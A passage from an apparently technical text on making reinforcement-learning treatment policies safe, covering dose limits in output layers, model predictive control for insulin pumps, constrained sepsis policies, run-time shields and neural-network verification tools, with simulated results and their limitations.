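Some limits don't need to be learned. If a policy chooses from a fixed list of treatments, the software can remove the forbidden ones before each choice. For the AI Clinician, a developer could remove the options with no vasopressor and almost no fluid whenever mean arterial pressure is below 55 mmHg. Removing them during training as well as at run time lets the optimiser find the best of the remaining options. The limit then holds at every decision, whatever network is used, as long as the pressure reading is correct. Several rules together can forbid every treatment, so the developer also has to specify what happens in that case.

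For a continuous dose, the last layer of the network can enforce the limit. If z is the network's unrestricted output, the formula

$a = 5 \cdot \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$

always gives a dose between 0 and 5 units, whatever the input and however badly training went. The ceiling can also depend on the state. In the earlier insulin example, half of the active insulin remained after each step, and a cap of 5 units per dose let the active amount approach 10. Replace the 5 in the formula by the smaller of 5 and 8 − e, where e is the insulin still active. If e starts at 8 or less, the next value is 0.5e plus the new dose, which is at most 0.5e + 8 − e and therefore never more than 8. The argument uses only the pump's own record and the assumed rate of fading. An injection that the patient gives by hand and does not enter would break it. It also leaves open whether 8 units of active insulin is safe for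 a particular person, a question that no output layer can settle.

### Model predictive control with a glucose network

To limit glucose itself, the controller has to predict it. Model predictive control solves a constrained optimisation problem at every step. It searches for a schedule of future doses that keeps predicted glucose within the limits, gives only the first dose, then takes a new measurement and repeats the search.

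In *Robust Data-Driven Control of Artificial Pancreas Systems using Neural Networks*, Dutta, Kushner and Sankaranarayanan used small neural networks as the patient model. Each network takes the last 180 minutes of glucose readings and insulin doses, at five-minute intervals, and predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. They had also tried predicting five minutes ahead, but those networks repeated the current reading because insulin had not had time to act.

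The researchers trained three networks per patient. One predicts mean glucose, the second an upper level that glucose should exceed at most 5% of the time, and the third a lower level that it should fall below at most 20% of the time. Quantile regression produces such levels by weighting errors unequally. For the upper level, a reading above the prediction counts 19 times as much as one equally far below it. The researchers also wanted a 5% limit for the lower level, which protects against hypoglycaemia, but the network they trained for it predicted too poorly to use, so they used the looser 20% limit.

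The optimiser needs these networks as equations. Each unit in them computes max(z, 0), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs. A variable v that can only be 0 or 1, together with a large constant M, expresses this exactly. The unit's output F has to satisfy

$F \ge z, \quad F \le z + Mv, \quad F \ge 0, \quad F \le M(1-v)$

The conditions force F = z when v = 0 and F = 0 when v = 1. The problem becomes a mixed-integer linear program, for which reliable solvers exist. The solver looks for doses that bring the predicted mean close to 140 mg/dL at the end of the planning period, with the lower level at 70 or above and the upper level at 210 or below. It also keeps each dose, and the total over several hours, within fixed bounds.

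The bounds on insulin are hard constraints on the patient's actual treatment, while the bounds on glucose are hard constraints only on the glucose level predicted for the end of the planning period. When no schedule satisfies all the constraints, the controller drops the upper glucose limit first and the target range second. If that fails, it reverts to the patient's usual background dose or stops insulin.

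Dutta and colleagues tested the controller only on simulated patients. For one set of tests, they had overnight records from 17 people and could fit adequate networks for 15 of them. A second network, trained on the same records, simulated each patient. For the other set, they used six virtual patients from the UVA/Padova equations, with large unannounced meals.

| | Patients from clinical records | Virtual patients |
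|---|---|---|
| Simulated trials | 15 patients × 100 | 6 patients × 180 |
| Length of a trial | 7.5 hours | 8.5 hours |
| Time in range | 68.9% | 92.95% |
| Trials with hypoglycaemia, per patient | 2.7 of 100 | 3.6 of 180 |
| Optimisations with no solution | about 6% | 2.8% |

The longest computation took under five seconds, which is fast enough for a decision every five minutes. But in about a third of the runs based on clinical records, simulated glucose began to swing by more than 20 mg/dL between readings, often after a jump in the starting data that probably came from recalibrating the sensor. Either network could have contributed to these swings, which make the 68.9% hard to interpret. A more serious weakness is that the researchers had excluded nights on which a patient became hypoglycaemic and needed carbohydrates, so the data contained few examples of the hypoglycaemia that the networks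 were supposed to prevent.

### Two recent sepsis studies

*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies a constrained MDP to 18,923 intensive-care stays from the MIMIC-III database. The policy chooses a fluid volume and a vasopressor dose every four hours. Its reward is the inverse of the SOFA score, which rates organ failure from 0 to 24. Two costs represent blood oxygen saturation below 92% and urine output below 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour. A third penalises combinations of patient state and dose unlike those in the records. The constraints limit the expected total of each cost. The researchers solved the problem with CPO in a simulator that predicts a patient's next state from the most similar recorded cases.

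The resulting policy had an estimated mortality of 1.38%, compared with 6.32% for the clinicians, and an average total reward of 111, compared with 73.5. Without the third cost, CPO's reward fell to 7.7 and its doses almost never resembled a clinician's. That policy still reduced the number of simulated states with low oxygen or low urine output, but this is very weak evidence of safety because it met the clinical limits in regions of the simulator for which there were no data.

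The third cost seems to account for most of the policy's performance. A variant that kept it as a penalty but had no clinical limits earned about the same reward, 112, and had an estimated mortality of 2.32%. The mortality figures are weak evidence because the policy was trained and evaluated on simulated patients derived from one set of records.

With the four-hour steps, a patient can deteriorate between two checks. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, June 2026) addresses this with a policy that chooses both the dose and the time of the next check. The policy is required to keep lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, at or below 8.5 mmol/L throughout the whole course with at least a chosen probability.

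A stricter limit at each check enforces this. If lactate could rise by 1.5 before the next check, it has to be at or below 7 now. Checking again sooner allows a higher value. In each interval, the patient may exceed the stricter limit or deteriorate faster than the bound allows, so eight intervals give 16 possible failures. If the permitted failure probability is 5% overall, each of these may have a probability of at most 0.05/16, or about 0.3%.

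Wang and colleagues tested the method on a simulator of one representative MIMIC-III patient, with 100 runs for each of five random seeds. The table gives the share of safe runs when the policy chose the timing of its checks and when the checks were evenly spaced. TRPO and SAC are standard RL algorithms without constraints.

| Training method | Policy chooses the timing | Even spacing |
|---|---|---|
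| CPO | 100% | 0.6% |
| Projection | 99.6% | 4.6% |
| TRPO | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| SAC | 25.8% | 0% |

Neither the constraint nor the flexible timing achieved much alone. The result is striking but falls well short of the theorem. The margin the theorem requires made training unstable, so the experiments used a constant one. The evaluation also assessed safety only after a critical time, shown as 20 hours in the plots, while the theorem covers the entire course. The limit is also very permissive. Lactate averaged 6.23 under the policy rated 100% safe, although Wang and colleagues acknowledge that intensive-care doctors consider lactate above 2 abnormal and associate values above 4 with much higher mortality.

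### Choosing a method and spotting failure

A limit that can be checked from the current measurements and the proposed dose belongs in the menu of actions or the output layer. There is no good reason to let an optimiser trade a maximum dose against reward. Model predictive control suits limits on the patient's future condition when the patient model predicts well over the period that matters and the solver is fast enough. Constrained MDPs are best for quantities that really are averages, such as total drug use in a ward, or for reducing a harm that another component then strictly limits.

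Among the constrained MDP methods, CPO's main advantage is that it stays near the limit throughout training. That matters for a robot that learns in a factory, but a treatment policy usually learns in a simulator, where violations during training harm nobody and only the finished policy has to meet the limit. A Lagrangian method is easier to program and may do just as well, provided the developer sets the constraint threshold d somewhat below the real limit and measures the saved policy's cost again on new simulated patients.

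Plots of cost, reward and the multiplier during training reveal the common failures:

| What the plots show | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Cost keeps swinging across the limit | The multiplier reacts too late, or the cost estimates are noisy; the last saved policy may be on the wrong side |
| The multiplier keeps rising and the cost stays too high | No policy can meet the limit, or training is stuck |
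| The multiplier stays at zero | The limit is too loose to matter, or the cost function misses the harm |
| Cost is near zero and reward has collapsed | The policy avoids harm by withholding treatment |

These plots show averages over patients, and often over training runs too, so one bad run in ten can go unnoticed. They also don't show how the harm is distributed among patients. In the two-treatment example, the optimal policy's cost curve would settle at 0.1 and look perfect. Developers should therefore report the cost for each simulated patient, including the worst, and the share of patients over the limit. It also helps to break the figures down by kidney function, weight and age, because a policy that always gives the risky treatment to the same kind of patient can have the same average cost as one that chooses at random.

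## Blocking unsafe doses at run time

Training can make dangerous actions rare without ruling them out. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 250 policies to steer around obstacles in a simple simulation. The five best hit nothing in 100 random trials, but a verifier found inputs that would make each of them act unsafely. In another set of runs, their collision rates were between 0.21% and 0.62% without a shield and zero with one. The shield replaced 5% to 11% of the actions. It also made each decision 31 to 40 times slower to compute, which would matter little for an insulin dose every five minutes.

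The earlier output layer used a preset cap of 8 units of active insulin, whereas a shield derives such limits from a patient model. The shield's guarantee holds for any policy, including a newly retrained one, as long as the patient model is correct.

### How a shield checks a dose

A shield needs a safe set. This is the set of states from which some choice of future actions keeps the patient within the limit, whatever else the patient model allows to happen. Each decision then has four steps:

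1. The policy proposes a dose.
2. The shield uses the patient model to compute the states that could follow.
3. If all of them lie in the safe set, the pump gives the proposed dose.
4. Otherwise, the shield substitutes a dose for which they do.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, define essentially this rule:

$\text{shield}(s,a) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \delta(s,a) \in W \\ a' & \text{otherwise, for some } a' \text{ with } \delta(s,a') \in W \end{cases}$

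Here W is the safe set and δ(s,a) is the state that follows from action a in state s. By definition, a patient who starts in W always has at least one suitable a′. The safety proof holds for any such a′, even one that is poor treatment. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore suggest having the policy rank its options so that the shield can use the highest-ranked safe one. For insulin, the obvious replacement is the largest safe dose below the proposed one.

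A shield can also remove unsafe actions before the policy chooses, as the menu rule described earlier does for the AI Clinician. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review, calls this pre-shielding, and uses post-shielding for replacing an unsafe action after the policy has chosen it. Pre-shielding leaves the final choice to the policy but requires a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Post-shielding works with any finished policy, even if the manufacturer keeps its workings secret.

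### Computing the safe set backwards

The computation starts with the set of unsafe states. It adds every state from which the environment could move into the set whatever the policy does, and repeats this step until no more states can be added. The states outside the final set are safe. If the model has finitely many states, the running time is proportional to the model's size.

Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a 100-litre water tank. Up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and the outflow may be zero. Once opened, the valve has to stay open for at least three seconds, so up to 6 litres may flow in before it can close. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

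A dose of insulin is a longer commitment, because the pump cannot take it back. Suppose glucose is 110 mg/dL, each unit of insulin eventually lowers it by 40, and the floor is 70. Suppose also that half of the active insulin acts in each time step and that the patient eats nothing. If e is the active insulin, including the proposed dose, and the pump then stops, the calculation runs as follows:

| Steps considered | Glucose at the end | Most active insulin that keeps it at 70 or above |
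|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 − 20e | 2 units |
| 2 | 110 − 30e | 1.33 units |
| 3 | 110 − 35e | 1.14 units |
| 4 | 110 − 37.5e | 1.07 units |
| All | 110 − 40e | 1 unit |

The safe set for any glucose level G is therefore

$G - 40e \ge 70$

At 110, total active insulin may be at most 1 unit. If 0.6 units are already active, the shield permits a dose of up to 0.4 units.

When glucose is 110 mg/dL and 2 units of insulin are active, no insulin action is safe. Even if the pump gives nothing more, glucose falls to 70, 50, 40 and 35, and settles at 30. A check that looks only one step ahead misses this because glucose is exactly 70 at that step, which is still allowed. One step earlier, the same patient had a glucose of 190 and 4 units active, one more than the limit at that glucose. The shield needed to withhold that unit while glucose was still above the target range. At 110, only carbohydrate can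 help, and it has to raise glucose by at least 40 mg/dL before the insulin takes effect. A shield that controls only the pump has to call for carbohydrate with an alarm, so its guarantee depends on the patient waking up and eating.

The last safe moment comes later for drugs that wear off quickly. Norepinephrine stops working within minutes after an infusion ends, whereas a dose of vancomycin or a litre of fluid stays in the body for hours.

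For some patients, no action may be safe under every outcome the patient model allows. For such cases, the 2025 review describes a probabilistic shield, which permits an action if the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps is at most ε, assuming the most cautious behaviour afterwards. But this limit applies to each decision separately. If ten doses each add an independent 1% risk, a shield with ε = 1% may permit them all, for a total risk of 9.6%.

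### Shielding in training or only in use

A developer can train a policy without the shield and add it afterward. But according to earlier work cited in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), such a policy may repeatedly attempt unsafe actions. An insulin policy with this problem might propose too much insulin after every meal, so the shield would in effect set the patient's doses.

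If the shield is active during training, the developer has to decide how to score a proposal that it replaced. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest either punishing the unsafe proposal or crediting it with the reward that the safe replacement earned. Punishment discourages unsafe proposals but does not guarantee that they stop, and crediting them gives the policy no reason to avoid them, so the shield has to stay on after training in both cases. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that a policy may come to depend on the shield and perform badly without it.

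*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that hard limits during training need not reduce the performance a policy can finally reach, if the same filter is active in training and in use. Many researchers had expected such a reduction. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a robotics paper with a learned filter, found that training with the filter also taught the policies to avoid unnecessary overrides.

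When a treatment policy learns in a simulator, the main reason to use the shield during training is to let the policy adapt to it. The developer should then also test the policy without the shield, to find out how a software fault in the shield would affect a patient.

### Justified Speculative Control

Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, take the rule for safe actions from a machine-checked proof. Their method, Justified Speculative Control, starts with a model in two parts. The first, ctrl, is a controller that permits several actions in each state. The second, plant, contains the differential equations of the physical system. Before any learning starts, the developer uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove a formula of the form

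$\text{init} \rightarrow [\{\text{ctrl};\, \text{plant}\}^*]\,\text{safe}$

It means that a system that starts in a state satisfying `init` will satisfy `safe` after any number of rounds, whichever permitted actions the controller takes. The proof uses an invariant, which for the insulin example could be G − 40e ≥ 70. This invariant implies that glucose is at least 70, because e cannot be negative, and it stays true after every dose the shield permits.

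A tool called ModelPlex then derives two run-time tests from the proved model. The controller monitor accepts an action only if the proved controller could have chosen it. The model monitor compares the states before and after an action, and accepts the change only if it is consistent with the equations. As long as the model monitor accepts the latest change, the policy may choose any action the controller monitor accepts, and it learns from the results.

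The theorem guarantees that every state reached during learning satisfies the property safe if the formula has a valid proof and the environment is "accurately modeled", meaning that every permitted action leads to a state that the equations allow. This guarantee extends to the finished policy if the developer supplies a fallback known to be safe.

Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated car that follows another. The table shows the outcomes from 12,848 starting states after 100,000 training steps. In the runs with disturbances, the simulator moved the cars 2 units closer together in 5% of steps, a change that the model did not account for.

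| | Crashes | Loses the car ahead | Follows steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified Speculative Control | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Ordinary RL | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Justified Speculative Control, with disturbances | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Ordinary RL, with disturbances | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The first row agrees with the theorem, but the policy braked so often that it lost the car ahead from 96% of the starting states. The proof does not rule this out, because it does not require the car to follow another. Ordinary RL did even worse at steady following, so the simple learning algorithm probably contributed more to the failure than the monitors did.

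After a mismatch, Justified Speculative Control lets the policy choose any action. Fulton and Platzer reason that the proof no longer establishes which actions are safe, so it cannot justify restricting them. One variant rewards the policy for returning to states that the model describes. When disturbances occurred in half the steps, this variant reduced crashes from 41 to 34.

Letting the policy choose doses freely after a mismatch is unacceptable, because it would expose the patient to experiments just when the body is reacting unexpectedly. The model monitor also can't detect a mismatch until the dose has begun to act. Suppose glucose is 190 mg/dL with 3 units of insulin active, half of which will act before the next reading. If each unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL, as the model assumes, the next reading should be 130 and glucose should settle at 70. If each unit actually lowers it by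 60, the next reading is 100 and the monitor raises the alarm, but the 1.5 units still active will lower glucose by another 90. A car can brake as soon as its monitor detects a mismatch, but stopping the pump at this point is too late.

A follow-up, *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), describes a method that guards against a model mismatch before it occurs. The method keeps several candidate models, permits only actions that are safe under all of them, and discards a model when observations contradict it. If the candidate effects were 40 and 60, the limit at a glucose of 190 would be 2 units, rising to 3 once the readings ruled out 60. The guarantee holds only if one of the candidate models is correct.

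### Two insulin controllers with safety limiters

Recent insulin controllers have used simpler safety components. Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025), in *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*, trained a policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard RL algorithm. The policy receives only the past hour of glucose readings and no meal announcements. A safety module then multiplies its dose by

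$c = \frac{G_t}{112.5}\left(\frac{G_t}{G_{t-1}}\right)^2$

where G_t is the latest reading and 112.5 mg/dL is the ideal level. The module also reduces doses at night, and it stops insulin when glucose is below 80.

The researchers trained a separate policy for each of the 30 virtual patients in Simglucose, an open-source version of the UVA/Padova simulator, and recorded ten simulated days for each. Median time in range was 87.45%, compared with 76.53% for a conventional controller that received meal announcements. The median patient spent 0.75% of the time with glucose below 70 mg/dL, the worst spent 2%, and no patient fell below 50 mg/dL. Even if the 300 simulated days were independent, seeing no days below 50 would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to three or four such days a year per patient.

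The formula contains no term for active insulin. At a steady glucose of 110 with 2 units active, the state in which any dose is unsafe, the module would pass 98% of the proposed daytime dose. It can also increase doses, raising the dose by 85% when a reading of 200 follows one of 196. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no theoretical proof" that the controller makes correct decisions.

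Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, added a second network, trained on each patient's simulated data, to predict glucose. The controller uses this network to simulate 30 possible courses of treatment over the next 30 minutes and discards those in which glucose falls too low. It then gives the first dose of the remaining course with the highest reward. If it discards every course, a limiter adjusts the policy's dose with the same formula that Zhao and colleagues used.

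The test used 10 virtual adults and 10 virtual children from the same simulator, with 100 one-day runs for each patient. The standard therapy in the table is a dosing formula that uses an estimate of the carbohydrate in each meal. All figures are percentages of time.

| | Adults: 70–180 | Adults: 54–70 | Adults: below 54 | Children: 70–180 | Children: 54–70 | Children: below 54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
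| Standard therapy | 69.85 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 66.47 | 6.01 | 1.94 |
| PPO alone | 69.97 | 1.32 | 0.11 | 53.17 | 3.22 | 0.29 |
| PPO with prediction and limiter | 72.51 | 1.52 | 0.10 | 55.21 | 3.02 | 0.19 |

In adults, the safety components improved time in range but barely changed time below 54 mg/dL, and time between 54 and 70 mg/dL rose slightly. Compared with standard therapy, the children had less low glucose but spent more time above 250 mg/dL (15.76% versus 4.62%).

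The 30-minute window ends well before insulin reaches its peak effect, so the check can pass a dose that causes low blood glucose an hour later. Huang and colleagues also give inconsistent thresholds for discarding a course, 54 mg/dL in one passage and 70 mg/dL in another, but a verifier would need a single value.

Both limiters were tested in simulation, but neither is a proved shield, because neither system has a safe set or a theorem that its replacement doses keep the patient inside one. The results are evidence of how the complete controllers performed on these virtual patients under the tested meals.

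### Over-blocking

A shield blocks more doses as its patient model covers more possibilities. Suppose that sensor readings may be up to 15 mg/dL too high, and that a unit of insulin may lower glucose by up to 60 instead of 40. The limit on active insulin at a reading of 110 then shrinks:

| What the shield allows for | Most active insulin |
|---|---|
| Exact reading, 40 mg/dL per unit | 1 unit |
| Reading up to 15 too high | 0.63 units |
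| Effect of up to 60 per unit | 0.67 units |
| Both | 0.42 units |

A patient with an accurate sensor and an ordinary response would get less than half the insulin that is safe for them, and could spend hours with high glucose as a result.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reduces this drawback with a shield that starts cautiously and becomes more permissive as it gathers measurements. The developer proves safety once, for a whole range of possible bounds on the unknown quantities, and statistical inference tightens the bounds at run time. Tighter bounds may add states to the safe set but must not remove any. The guarantee becomes probabilistic because noisy measurements can make the inferred bounds wrong. The paper's introductory examples are trains, where the unknown is a fixed property of the brakes or the slope of the track. But a person's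 response to insulin changes with exercise and illness, so an inferred bound may be wrong a few days later.

Meals cause over-blocking that better measurement cannot remove. If a patient's glucose reads 110 and the meal they are about to eat will raise it by 40, a dose of 2 units is safe, provided that the food acts as fast as the insulin. If the patient then doesn't eat, glucose will fall toward 30. The shield must either rely on the patient's announcement of a meal or block an ordinary mealtime dose.

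### Oscillation and unsafe fallbacks

A policy can also repeatedly move towards a limit and be pushed back by the shield. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, call this chattering and explain how it can itself break a limit. The shield's guarantee depends on bounds for the model's error, and those bounds may not hold for rapid input changes that were absent from the data behind the model. Their filter simulates the policy's next ten actions and minimises the total correction over all of them, so it intervenes earlier and more gently. On a small drone, this reduced the swings near the boundary from 16.3 to 3.6 cm.

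With insulin, the swings are slower and more dangerous. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a rule-based shield often gave worse results than no shield at all. The shield responded to high glucose with large extra doses of insulin, which caused hypoglycaemia. It then recommended food, and glucose rose again. A shield that used a learned predictor did better in most settings. A simple precaution is to let the shield reduce insulin but never add any. It then cannot cause an overdose itself, though it can still leave glucose too high.

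The shield also needs a fallback for patients outside the safe set, perhaps because they started there or because the patient model was wrong. The 2025 review gives braking and landing as examples of fallbacks. A landed drone can stay on the ground indefinitely, but medicine has few such resting states. Stopping insulin is right for an hour while glucose is falling, but stopping it for too long leads to ketoacidosis, and stopping a vasopressor can make blood pressure collapse. The limiter of Huang and colleagues has a more immediate fault, because its formula still gives half of the proposed daytime dose when every simulated course is unsafe and glucose has just fallen from 62 to 60.

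Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues use a filter that passes an action only if it can find a plan leading from the next state to a region where a known controller can keep the system indefinitely. The rest of that plan serves as a fallback at the following step, and it remains available as long as the filter's model is accurate. For an insulin pump, the region might be steady glucose on the patient's usual background dose. The developer would have to prove that this dose keeps glucose steady, including overnight and after exercise.

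## Checking a single decision of the neural network

A shield checks proposed doses one at a time during treatment, whereas a neural-network verifier runs before treatment starts and checks a whole range of inputs at once, without a patient model.

Marzari and colleagues define such a check by a network f, a region X of possible inputs and a set Y of forbidden outputs. The network passes if

$f(x) \notin Y \quad \text{for every } x \in X$

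They call this step-wise verification, because it covers a single decision and leaves out what the dose then does to the patient.

The following policy is small enough to check by hand. G is the glucose reading in mg/dL, and ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0, the same kind of unit as in the glucose networks described earlier:

$f(G) = 0.05\,\text{ReLU}(G-120) - 0.05\,\text{ReLU}(G-200)$

The policy gives a dose of zero for readings up to 120 mg/dL. Above that, the dose rises by 0.05 units for each mg/dL until it reaches its maximum of 4 units at 200. Let X be the readings from 190 to 210 and Y the doses above 4.2 units. The policy passes the check because its dose never exceeds 4 units, so no reading in X leads to a dose in Y. Nobody could see this at a glance for a network with hundreds of neurons, but the methods below would treat both networks the same way.

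### Constraint solving

A constraint solver receives the network as a set of equations, together with the negation of the requirement. Here it searches for a G between 190 and 210 for which the dose is above 4.2. Any such G is a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exists, the network meets the requirement.

The first unit is on throughout the range, because G − 120 is at least 70. The second can be off or on, which leaves two cases:

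- If G is at most 200, the second unit gives 0. The dose is 0.05(G − 120), which is at most 4.0.
- If G is at least 200, the dose is 0.05(G − 120) − 0.05(G − 200). The two G terms cancel and leave exactly 4.0.

The dose stays below 4.2 in both cases, so the limit holds. With a limit of 3.9, the solver could have returned G = 199 as a counterexample, since the dose there is 3.95.

This method is exact, but every unit that could be either on or off doubles the number of cases, so thirty such units give more than a billion. Solvers avoid checking most of these cases by learning from contradictions. If two units can never be on together, the solver records this and skips every later case in which both are on.

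### Interval and linear bounds

Bounding methods give up exactness for speed. The simplest computes a lowest and a highest value for each unit separately. For readings from 190 to 210, the first unit lies between 70 and 90 and the second between 0 and 10. The highest conceivable dose combines the largest first term with the smallest second term:

$0.05 \cdot 90 - 0.05 \cdot 0 = 4.5$

This is above 4.2, so the method proves nothing. It hasn't found a counterexample either, because the first unit reaches 90 only at a reading of 210 and the second is 0 only at 200 or below. No single reading produces both. The intervals don't record that the two units share an input.

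Linear bounds keep that information by enclosing each uncertain unit between straight lines in G. For any slope α between 0 and 1, the second unit is never below the line α(G − 200). Putting this line in place of the unit gives

$f(G) \le 0.05(G-120) - 0.05\,\alpha\,(G-200)$

The right-hand side is largest at G = 210, where it equals 4.5 − 0.5α. With α = 0 the line is flat and the bound is 4.5, no better than the intervals. With α = 0.5 the bound is 4.25, still slightly too high. With α = 1 it is 4.0, which proves the limit without splitting into cases. Every choice of α gives a valid bound, so a program can adjust the slopes to find the tightest one. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, does this for all the uncertain units of a network on a graphics processor.

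### Branch and bound

In larger networks, even the best slopes often leave a gap. Verifiers then use branch and bound, the repeated splitting described earlier. They can split either an input's range or a unit's on and off states.

If the verifier splits the example at 200, intervals give a bound of 4.0 for the lower half but still give 4.5 for the upper half, where the first unit can be as high as 90 and the second as low as 0. To tighten the upper half's bound, the verifier must either keep the formula G − 200 for the second unit, so that the terms cancel, or split further. Above 200, a piece w mg/dL wide has an interval bound of 4.0 + 0.05w, so three equal pieces are enough.

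| Method | Upper bound on the dose | Result for a limit of 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4.5 | Undecided |
| Linear bound, slope 0.5 | 4.25 | Undecided |
| Linear bound, slope 1 | 4.0 | Proved |
| Split at 200, terms cancelled | 4.0 | Proved |
| Intervals on four pieces | 4.17 | Proved |

The number of pieces depends on how close the limit is to the true maximum. For a limit of 4.01, the interval method would need 50 pieces above 200, and for a limit of exactly 4.0 it would never finish. The number of pieces also grows quickly with the number of inputs. If each input is split into four, seven inputs produce 16,384 pieces and fourteen produce about 268 million.

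### Computational cost

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, and one set of test problems shows why. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe networks that encode 3-SAT, a classic logic puzzle. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", and the task is to find true and false values that satisfy all of them. A single unit can represent this clause if 1 stands for true and 0 for false:

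$\text{ReLU}(x_3 - x_1 - x_2)$

Each clause has a unit that outputs 1 when the clause is false and 0 otherwise. These outputs add up to 0 exactly when every clause is true, and other units rule out in-between values such as 0.5. If a verifier could quickly decide for any network whether this total can be 0, it could also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

Current verifiers can take exponential time in the worst case. NP-hardness doesn't prove that every possible method must take that long, and it implies little about how hard a particular dosing network is to verify. For example, a glucose predictor with 16 hidden units, like one discussed below, has at most 65,536 combinations of on and off units, which a computer can check one by one.

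### What current verifiers can do

Each year a competition runs the leading tools on the same tasks. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on the 3,373 tasks of the main track. The table shows five of these tools. The last column counts wrong answers and missing counterexamples together.

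| Tool | Approach | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds, branch and bound | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | A mixture of bounds, exact solving and splitting | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | Bounding shapes that track shared inputs, with splitting | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | Constraint solving combined with bounds | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
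| SuperSimple | Counterexample search, then linear bounds without splitting | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

The winner settled 94% of the tasks. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues report in *Clip-and-Verify* that it had also won every year from 2021 to 2025. Two people at Stony Brook University produced the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months, using the AI coding tool Claude Code to write the program.

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters. Its tasks range from changing one pixel of an image to changing all of them, and a tiny region X makes verification easier because it leaves most units permanently on or off. A set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks has only 300 units and about 13,000 parameters per network, yet when researchers first verified them, some properties took days and some runs never finished. The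 competition now allows 116 seconds for each property. Hard cases remain even among networks trained to be easy to verify. On six such image classifiers, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 tasks (about 5%) unfinished after 1,000 seconds each, and for one classifier the share was 14%.

Dosing networks are usually small and have few inputs, so computing time will rarely be the main obstacle. Errors in the verifier are a bigger worry. The organisers usually don't know the true answer to a task, so they discover a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. A tool with no recorded errors may therefore still have produced false proofs. One set of tasks addresses this by planting counterexamples that the usual search methods tend to miss. A better remedy, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. This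 would help the vancomycin proof, which took its solver's result as an axiom.

A tool may also report a property as proved without having proved it. The developer of SobolBox, another entrant, describes its positive results as high-confidence but unsound, because the tool infers the output range from samples. In 2025 it gave 55 wrong answers, or 437 when the organisers allowed a small rounding tolerance for counterexamples. Another tool, NNV, has a mode for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. A safety claim should therefore name both the tool and the mode used.

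Rounding causes a subtler problem, because most verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, whereas a pump computes with a limited number of digits. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another. A simple precaution is to prove a slightly stricter dose limit, such as 4.19 units instead of 4.2.

### Testing whether more insulin lowers predicted glucose

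A developer can build a fixed maximum dose into the output layer, so checking that maximum is, by itself, a weak reason to run a verifier. Verification is more useful for learned predictors, which have no such obvious limit.

Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020), in *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, tested whether neural networks respect the basic physiological fact that, with everything else equal, more insulin should never raise predicted glucose. They had reason to expect violations because people take large doses of insulin just before meals, and the meals then raise their glucose. A network that receives the insulin record but no reliable record of meals can attribute the rise to the insulin.

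The data came from the observation period of a clinical trial in people with type 1 diabetes aged 11 to 57, with about 38 days of sensor and pump records per person. The paper gives the number of people as 24 in one place and 29 in another. Each network received seven glucose readings and seven insulin doses from the past half hour and predicted glucose 60 minutes ahead. The researchers excluded sequences with a meal between the inputs and the predicted reading, but a meal during the half hour of inputs could still have affected the data.

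Three networks were trained. The first was a standard network with two layers of eight units each. The second processed glucose and insulin separately in its first layer, a design taken from the model predictive controller of Dutta and colleagues. The third had the same design, with restrictions on its weights.

To test a network, the researchers placed two identical copies side by side. Both copies received the same inputs, except that one of the seven insulin doses was larger by ε in the second copy. They then computed the maximum of the difference

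$z = f(x_1,\dots,x_j+\varepsilon,\dots,x_{14}) - f(x_1,\dots,x_j,\dots,x_{14}), \quad 0 \le \varepsilon \le 0.1$

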